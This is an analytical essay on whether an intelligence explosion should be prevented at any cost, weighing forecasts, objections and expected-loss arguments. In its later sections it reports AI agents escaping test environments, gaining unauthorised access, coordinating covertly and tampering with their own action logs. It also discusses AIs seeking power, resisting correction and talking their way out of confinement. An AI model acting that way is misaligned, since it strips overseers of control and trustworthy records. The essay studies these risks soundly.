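# Should an intelligence explosion be prevented at any cost?

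## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean to forbid one

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI so effectively that each gain speeds up the next, and AI soon far exceeds human ability. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades mathematicians and science-fiction writers speculated about it. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners and legislators began to propose bans on the kind of AI that might start one. Some people go further and say governments must prevent an intelligence explosion at any cost.

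The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

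Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. A machine could start the loop by surpassing people at designing AI, even if it were worse than them at other tasks, such as writing novels. A law against machines that outdo humans at everything might therefore not cover the machine that starts the loop. Good himself wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

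Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be sudden, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, but humans can try things out in their heads first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such trials much faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us.

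Vinge was not reassured by Good's proviso about docility. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail, because a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could soon come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He also expected strict built-in rules to make a machine less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the unrestricted ones.

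### Three meanings of "singularity"

Vinge called the event the Singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity", though Vinge read him as meaning ordinary progress that keeps getting quicker. People later used the word in such muddled ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, separated its meanings into three theses.

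One thesis is accelerating change, the idea that technology speeds up its own development, so the coming decades will bring more change than the recent past suggests. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. In its strong form, the acceleration follows smooth curves, so a careful forecaster can predict roughly when AI will arrive. Another thesis, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours will do, just as you can't predict a chess computer's moves unless you play as well as it does. The third thesis is Good's intelligence explosion.

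People often confuse three ideas that conflict in their strong forms: that current technological trends will continue, that there is a limit to prediction, and that there will be an intelligence explosion. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 to predict what superhuman machines will be doing denies that there is any limit to prediction. They also deny the explosion, because it would bend the curve sharply upwards as soon as machines did the designing.

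Yudkowsky compares the strong form of the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence makes possible, on average, half of another improvement of similar size, then one improvement leads to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which adds up to one more, and the process dies out. With an average of 0.9, it leads to nine more and still dies out. Above 1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. Self-improvement therefore causes an explosion only if the average stays above 1.

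The proposed bans target only the intelligence explosion. No legislature could outlaw the unpredictability of the future, and a law that stopped AI from building better AI might not slow improvements in batteries, vaccines or telescopes. Below, "technological singularity" means the upheaval that people expect an intelligence explosion to cause.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

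Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach that level of ability, but it may not be the only way. Human researchers might get there gradually over fifty years, without an explosion at any point. A ban on superintelligence would forbid this slow route too.

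Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces their more capable successors. AI companies differ on how much of that work AI must do for the term to apply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that nobody has reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) applies it to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. By OpenAI's definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way.

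The laboratories now try to measure how far it has gone. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work entirely without people in any measured area. OpenAI estimated in its November report that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double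 the share in March. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to the company's September report. They also supply most of the ideas, though less exclusively than before. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every central idea behind September's GPT-6 Astra model to humans, but said they had worked out some of those behind November's GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent.

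Observers disagree about whether this is the beginning of Good's loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found them split between those who saw the early stages of a feedback loop and those who saw only people using better tools. The best outside evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, and that human researchers remained in control. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence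 that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this. A roughly doubled pace is also equally consistent with the start of an explosion and with a single step up to a faster but steady speed, and only a rate that kept rising would distinguish the two.

### Existential risk and transhumanism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but never recover what they have lost, for example as the permanent subjects of machines they cannot overrule. The definition excludes many horrors, such as a war that killed a billion people but left survivors who could eventually rebuild. Vinge considered both halves when he listed physical extinction as one possible result of the Singularity and then suggested it might not be the scariest, given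 how humans treat animals.

Many of the people who first took the intelligence explosion seriously also hoped it would bring benefits. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and restricted intelligence. Vinge's paper shares much of this view. Alongside AI, it describes "intelligence amplification", which means improving human minds by joining them more closely to computers. He thought this was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. When he imagined a universe full of benevolent machine gods, he remarked that he might wish to become one. For a transhumanist, a ban has a drawback that other people may not notice, since the machines it forbids might have helped to cure ageing.

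### From no restriction to a ban at any cost

Governments have more to choose from than a ban or nothing. The main options, from the loosest to the strictest, are these:

| Policy | What it forbids | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nothing specific to advanced AI | Does not arise |
| Targeted safety rules | Building or releasing a system without the required tests or safeguards | The developer meets the requirement |
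| Slowing | Going faster than an agreed pace | Safety research and oversight catch up |
| Conditional moratorium | Building superintelligence, for now | Stated conditions, such as proof of safety and public consent |
| Permanent ban | Building superintelligence, with no end date | Repeal, if the costs come to look too high |
| Ban at any cost | Building superintelligence, with no end date | Nothing: no cost or benefit counts against it |

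In September 2026, the best-known figures in the American debate all held positions in the upper half of the table. Ghaffary recorded these positions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown.

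OpenAI had already tried to restrain itself. After discovering in July that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In August it put extra security restrictions on its Astra models. A narrow rule like this can leave the total effort almost unchanged. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent, but researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by moving work to other models.

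The pause described in Anthropic's June paper would be a conditional moratorium if its terms were written into law. The paper says the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, and that Anthropic would expect to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

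The two strictest policies, a permanent ban and a ban at any cost, are easy to confuse because both last indefinitely. They differ in what their supporters would give up to keep the ban. A government with a permanent ban could still decline to fight a war over a data centre abroad, or repeal the ban after learning that it was holding back treatments for common diseases. A government committed to a ban at any cost could not count the harm of a war or the loss of those treatments as a reason to relent. Such a policy is absolute precaution, which forbids a technology because of its worst outcome and lets no harm or lost benefit count against the ban. It goes well beyond ordinary precaution, which holds that a society may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it.

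### The argument for absolute precaution

Set out in steps, the case for the strictest policy runs:

1. An intelligence explosion is possible.
2. An intelligence explosion could destroy humanity.
3. A loss of that size outweighs every cost of preventing it.
4. A ban would prevent it.
5. Therefore governments should ban it, whatever the price.

The argument for preventing an intelligence explosion at any cost has several steps, and people reject different ones. Vinge accepted that an explosion was possible and might end the human race, but he thought a ban would be useless. He wrote that the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Anthropic grants that fully self-improving AI may come and that humans may lose control of it. But it weighs a slowdown against the danger that the least cautious developers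 would use it to catch up, so it does not hold that an explosion must be prevented whatever the consequences.

Only premise 3 supports the phrase "at any cost". Without it, the other premises support a ban only if it does more good than harm. Premise 2 is only that an explosion *could* destroy humanity, which is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. A defender must therefore use premise 3 to hold that even a small chance of the loss outweighs harms that are certain. Premise 4 is also a strong claim. A ban that delayed an explosion by ten years, or made it half as likely, would bring less benefit than defenders of the argument claim, but would do the same harm.

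The reasoning does not by itself favour prohibition. Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Anyone who shares that belief can use premise 3 unchanged to conclude that the machine must be built, whatever the sacrifice.

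## The case for and against treating it as an existential threat

The first two premises of that argument, that an intelligence explosion is possible and that it could destroy humanity, each need their own evidence. AI might improve itself very quickly and still do what people told it to do, or people might lose control of AI they had built slowly, without an explosion.

### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

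Good set out his idea in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned it into an argument that people can accept or reject one premise at a time. Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is superintelligence. The premises are:

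1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

Chalmers's premises imply that superintelligence is coming. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A ban that worked would be a defeater, so someone can accept every premise and still think that governments could stop the explosion.

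In support of premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. Someone could reply that the brain is not mechanical, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers thought these replies weak, but in 2010 he still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at only somewhere over one half.

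Premise 2 depends on how people make the first AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence all the time, but, as Chalmers points out, improving the way they conceive would not make their children geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain would likewise be no more intelligent than the brain. But people who have trained a machine to human level can usually go on to improve the training method. Developers train today's leading AI systems, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

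Premise 3 is Good's loop, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a given proportional increase in a machine's intelligence makes it better at designing intelligent machines by the same proportion. He thinks opponents have their best chance here. A 10 per cent gain might allow only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations followed, the machines would never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the starting point.

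Many people also doubt that intelligence is a single thing that a machine can have more or less of. Chalmers replies that the argument works with any skill that helps a system build other systems with more of that skill, such as programming. Programming skill would then explode, along with any abilities that tend to accompany it. He finds it more plausible that these would include scientific skill than happiness. It is an open question whether they would include wisdom or the ability to take over the world.

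### How returns to research decide the outcome

Whether AI improving AI leads to runaway growth depends on whether each improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 24, so any number of them would finish within two years. In practice, physical limits would stop the doublings at some point. If each doubling takes longer than the last, growth slows, even though AI is still improving AI.

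| Length of each doubling, after a first one of 12 months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Half the last | Just under 2 years | All doublings finish within 2 years |
| 10 per cent shorter than the last | 6.5 years | All doublings finish within 10 years |
| Same as the last | 10 years | Growth continues at a steady rate |
| 25 per cent longer than the last | 33 years | Growth keeps slowing |

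Which row applies depends on two opposing effects of each advance. It gives developers a larger and faster workforce of AI researchers, but it also uses up an easy discovery and leaves harder ones. Researchers express the balance as r, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty and progress accelerates. Progress continues at a constant pace when r is exactly 1 and slows when r is below 1.

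The most prominent recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three fields of AI research to estimate r and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

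These values imply a slower acceleration than a series in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. In the simplest model, where twice the workforce does twice the research, each doubling would be about 11 per cent shorter than the last if r is 1.2, and about 28 per cent shorter if r is 1.9. If the first doubling took 12 months, the whole series would take about nine years in the slower case and three and a half in the faster one. A shorter first doubling would reduce both totals proportionally.

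The estimates also assume full automation, which nobody has reached. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before it. In the model, growth in research capacity depends on the weaker of two effects of better AI: more effective computing power and fewer tasks that only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run therefore cannot cause an explosion by itself if some of the work continues to require people.

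### Objections to runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence and disputes only what would happen next. He first points out how much growth the hypothesis requires. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most advocates expect faster growth. Rapid growth also tends to stop. A famous model published in 1960 projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth later slowed.

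Thorstad's most substantial objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would meet the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself, whoever is working on it. AI developers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from their training data, which they can do only once.

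The example of chips also supports the other side. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years for most of that period because companies added enough research to offset its falling productivity. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra research. The value of r measures whether it would supply enough, so an estimate above 1 already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

Thorstad has a stronger objection to Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observed that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse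 at designing machines. The estimates of r are better evidence than one anecdote, but they also come from past progress, and r could fall below 1 after a few rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad also objects that in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has grown linearly at best. Whether performance growth looks linear depends heavily on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had noticed the same problem in his own argument for an intelligence explosion, which can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

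The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the last tenth stayed as slow, the whole process would run only ten times faster. Computing power may be such a bottleneck, since developers need it to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power. Its main estimate is that labour substitutes very well, so a software explosion could happen without many more chips. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, computing power may remain a limit however many AI researchers there are. Chan and colleagues think the existing data are not enough to tell which is right. They also note that large training runs can take three months or more,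 and that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that bottlenecks matter but have not stopped the acceleration. In informal polls in October, employees who used its most capable internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reported. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence and noted that speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR itself measured a rough doubling of pace in the company's models, though it thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about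 possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and so might exaggerate the real improvement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) addressed the same worry in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a defense of his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Cindy Wu had objected that most of the work in AI research lies in defining a measure of progress that a system cannot game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had commissioned, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training since 2019 than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, methods that AI researchers can use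 without expertise in any other field. If he is right, AI could take over that work as well.

### More's surge

Max More, a philosopher and early advocate of transhumanism, objected to the idea of a sudden explosion on different grounds. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he described a "Singularity as Surge", in which progress would keep accelerating and transform human life within a historically short period, but in stages, with different people at different points along the way. He complained that forecasters extended technical trends and ignored the economic, political, cultural and psychological factors that slow change. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose in the mid-1990s, because companies first had to reorganise their work. His best guess was that the surge would come around the middle of this century.

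Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends, and that progress would flow around legal and ethical obstacles like a river around stones. He still thought a surge was possible, because exponential growth, though never infinite, can look explosive to anyone who cannot keep up.

More's example is a good guide to how long hospitals or building firms might take to change, but a worse guide to AI research, because AI companies do that work almost entirely on computers, can use a new model in it at once, and have strong commercial reasons to do so. The loop could therefore speed up inside a few companies while the rest of the economy was still reorganising. Chan and colleagues partly agree with More about what would follow. They accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much at first, because experiments, supply chains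 and regulation take time.

A slower process could still be dangerous. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, argues that a weak singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth by many factors of ten, and much weaker against, for example, five years of progress in one.

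Forecasters disagree about how likely a fast intelligence explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from November 2026, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (he said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 per cent. They differ mainly over whether better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips, could keep AI improving itself through many tenfold gains. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could. But his view has changed considerably since April 2025, when *AGI is still 30 years away* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) introduced him as someone who did not find an intelligence explosion plausible.

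### Why a superintelligence might harm people

An AI could cause a catastrophe without hating people if its goals differed from those its developers intended. Developers don't write an AI's goals by hand but adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasise this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training with evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, and note that humans then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide no energy. In the same way, they argue, an AI trained to be helpful could end up pursuing a goal that resembled helpfulness only in the situations it met during training.

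A strange goal becomes dangerous in a very capable AI because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and impossible to achieve once someone has switched the system off. An AI with almost any goal would therefore have a reason to gather power and avoid correction. Greater intelligence would not obviously fix this, because an AI could understand what people want without sharing those goals.

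Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion would make the problem harder to catch, because people doing less of the research would lose both the chances and the expertise to spot mistakes, and an AI with the wrong goals could corrupt the training of its successors. They add that even if AI obeyed perfectly, a state or company that got far ahead could escape every existing check on its power. Michael Nielsen, a research scientist, also worries about obedient AI in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He points out that deeper understanding of the world tends to bring destructive uses along with good ones. If there is an easy way to end humanity that people are not smart enough to find, a superintelligence could find it for whoever asked.

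Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get only one attempt at solving these problems. Engineers normally learn from failure, as when a bridge collapses and they build the next one stronger. Developers can likewise test and repair an AI that is too weak to overpower them. But the first AI that could overpower them must already have the right goals, because otherwise nobody will be able to fix it. Tests on weaker systems cannot show whether it will have those goals, since a weak system may behave well only until it can get away with behaving badly. Their book compares this with space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach if something goes wrong in flight.

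The strength of this argument depends partly on how quickly AI improves. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a few weeks, there may be no failures in between to learn from. In the slower surge More expects, many increasingly capable systems would fail in limited ways over many years, and people could learn from each failure. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the last step is still untested. That is true, but it does not make failure certain, since engineers sometimes get something right the first time after long practice on similar projects.

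### What sceptics answer

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has used this kind of argument to call for an international treaty against superintelligence. A 2026 reply in the magazine Persuasion rejects almost every step. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that comparing machines with people is futile. It also argues that self-programming is nothing new, since programmers moved from machine instructions to languages such as Fortran and can now write instructions in plain English. It adds that nearly every real process of improvement eventually reaches a steady state, and it calls the idea that machines would decide to exterminate humanity preposterous.

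The first objection does not apply to Chalmers's version, which needs only a skill like programming, not a general measure of intelligence. The second does not account for the difference between translating instructions and doing research. A Fortran compiler carries out a method that a programmer has chosen, whereas AI systems have found better solutions to a research problem in AI safety on their own, as Chan and colleagues report. The point about steady states is surely correct, but it leaves open where growth would stop. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

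*Persuasion*'s best argument is that AI could also save humanity. An AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it, and might help with asteroids, climate change or the collapse of food supplies. The existential risks of building superintelligence should therefore be weighed against those it might remove. However, viruses copy and spread themselves, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject vaccines, so faster design could help the attacker first.

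The reply also claims that AI is more transparent than ever because users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. Events in the summer of 2026 made this claim harder to believe.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got out of a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents built a makeshift message board, coordinated through it, gained internet access without permission and took private information from Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Later that month Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies during security tests, according to coverage collected in Liron Shapira's *Anthropic's AI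 Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (2026).

These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably keep a capable system inside a test, or rely on the system's own records to learn what it did. They are much weaker evidence about goals. The developers had given the agents hacking tasks, and a system can go too far in an assigned task without having any lasting aim of its own. The agents also did not improve themselves or take control of anything that people could not take back. People found out, and the companies published accounts of what had happened. Engineers can learn from recoverable failures like these, though Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a more capable system to be better at hiding.

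METR had already investigated whether something similar could happen inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study of their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. The word "minimal" matters because starting such a deployment is far easier than sustaining it while people try to shut it down.

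### Multiplying and adding risks

People who agree about the individual dangers can still get very different totals, depending on how they combine them. In 2023, More and the futurist David Wood argued about this after More published an essay on AI risk that used a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. For the catastrophe to happen, an AI would need real intelligence, the ability to act as an agent, the ability to affect the world, and an alien morality. It would also have to be uncontrollable, unique, self-improving and deceptive. If all eight conditions must hold, and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is their probabilities multiplied together. At 50 per cent each, that gives 0.4 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it gives 43 per cent, so moderate changes in the inputs can change the result about a hundredfold.

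Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways. Its makers might misconfigure it, criminals might hack it, it might meet a situation nobody had foreseen, or it might interact badly with other AIs. Each of these routes would add to the total risk. If there were four independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance of avoiding all four would be 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81 per cent, leaving a risk of about 19 per cent.

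Both calculations assume independence. If the events tend to occur together, the calculation with eight conditions understates the risk and the one with four routes overstates it. If the eight conditions always occurred together, their joint probability at 50 per cent each would be 50 per cent. If the four routes always opened together, the total risk would be only 5 per cent. Some of the eight conditions do seem to be linked, since an AI that can improve itself is probably also better at deceiving people and escaping their control. Two of the conditions also look unnecessary, because several AIs could be as dangerous as a single one, and an AI that nobody could stop would not need to deceive anyone. Without those two conditions, the results rise to 1.6 per cent and 53 per cent.

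Wood's approach has a difficulty too. He also writes that a catastrophe would come from adverse developments in two or more of the factors he lists, so one factor alone would not be enough. If at least two of four independent factors had to go wrong, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the risk would be about 1.4 per cent.

In a comment under Wood's article, More conceded a good deal. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying his factors and had ended up just listing them as obstacles to disaster. He agreed that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks, but still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to assess the scenario in which AI wipes everyone out. A sensible calculation would use both methods, multiplying the conditions along each route to disaster and then combining the routes, but it would still need probabilities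 that nobody knows how to measure.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the technique that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, gives one of the highest current estimates of the danger from a leading researcher. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. On the current path, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Kokotajlo says that people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. By contrast, the sceptic in *Persuasion* thinks AI is much more likely to help humanity survive than to end it.

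Part of this spread arises because the forecasters are estimating different things. Erdil's 20 per cent is the chance of a very fast explosion by a certain date. It includes explosions that turn out well and leaves out disasters that arrive later or more slowly, so it is not a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Christiano's 50 per cent is the chance of disaster if nobody slows down.

The rest of the spread reflects real disagreement. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ over how far software can improve without more chips, and over how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem to treat people well. Friendly behaviour in a system that people can still switch off is some evidence about its successors, but the one-attempt argument implies that it could be poor evidence about a system that people cannot switch off, and nobody can safely build such a system to find out.

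Nielsen argued in 2023 that the arguments both for and against the risk are weak because the problem is so difficult, and that many people therefore follow their friends, their interests or their first impressions. He contrasted this with physics. As a teenager he thought it obviously wrong that time could pass at different rates for different observers, until the evidence forced him to accept it, and physicists had settled the question quickly. No comparable evidence has forced either side to give way on superintelligence. Erdil's change of view since 2025 suggests that evidence can now persuade at least some people about whether an explosion could happen, though there is less sign that it is changing minds about whether one would be fatal.

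Nielsen also dislikes the phrase "probability of doom", because the probability depends on what people choose to do. He had heard staff at AI companies quote their own figures fatalistically, as though they were forecasting the weather. Christiano avoids this mistake by using his estimate, a 50 per cent chance of disaster, to argue for a conditional moratorium. He wants developers to pause progress on the most advanced AI methods until their security and their ability to control AI have caught up, but he does not claim that the pause must go ahead at any cost.

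## How enormous stakes are supposed to justify any cost

Even if the danger is as great as Christiano fears, a defender of a ban at any cost needs premise 3 of the argument for absolute precaution, which is that the loss of humanity outweighs every cost of preventing it. Defenders usually support this premise by calculating expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

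Let p be the chance that an intelligence explosion ends in an existential catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of a ban. If the ban works perfectly and does no other harm, it is worth its cost when

p × L > C

Suppose a ban would do as much harm as 100 million deaths, through delayed medicines, lost income and so on. If L is the death of the 8 billion people alive today, the ban is worthwhile only when p is above 1.25 per cent. If L also includes everyone who might have lived later, it is far larger and the threshold falls. With L at 10²³ lives, the ban is worthwhile when p is above one in a quadrillion. However much harm the ban does, a large enough L outweighs it, as long as p is not zero. This is how people conclude that something that could end everything should be prevented at any cost.

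### Bostrom's estimate of the stakes

The figure of 10²³ comes from *Astronomical Waste*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

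Bostrom's other estimate is much higher because it counts simulated people. Computers built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives per century. Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. The correct figure is about 3 × 10²⁸, but he says that what matters is only that the numbers are huge.

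Bostrom concludes from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than haste, even though settling the galaxies one second sooner would add trillions of lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the future consists of a billion equally good years, starting it 10 million years late loses one hundredth of its value, as does a rise of one percentage point in the chance of losing everything. Since galaxies last for more than a billion years, Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a pause of a century would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in ten million.

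Bostrom concludes that for anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". This conclusion assumes an impersonal moral view, which also counts people whose existence depends on what we choose. Bostrom accepts that on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, speed matters too, because people alive today are growing old.

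He later turned his conclusion into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, maxipok depends on probabilities.

### When the ban has its own existential risk

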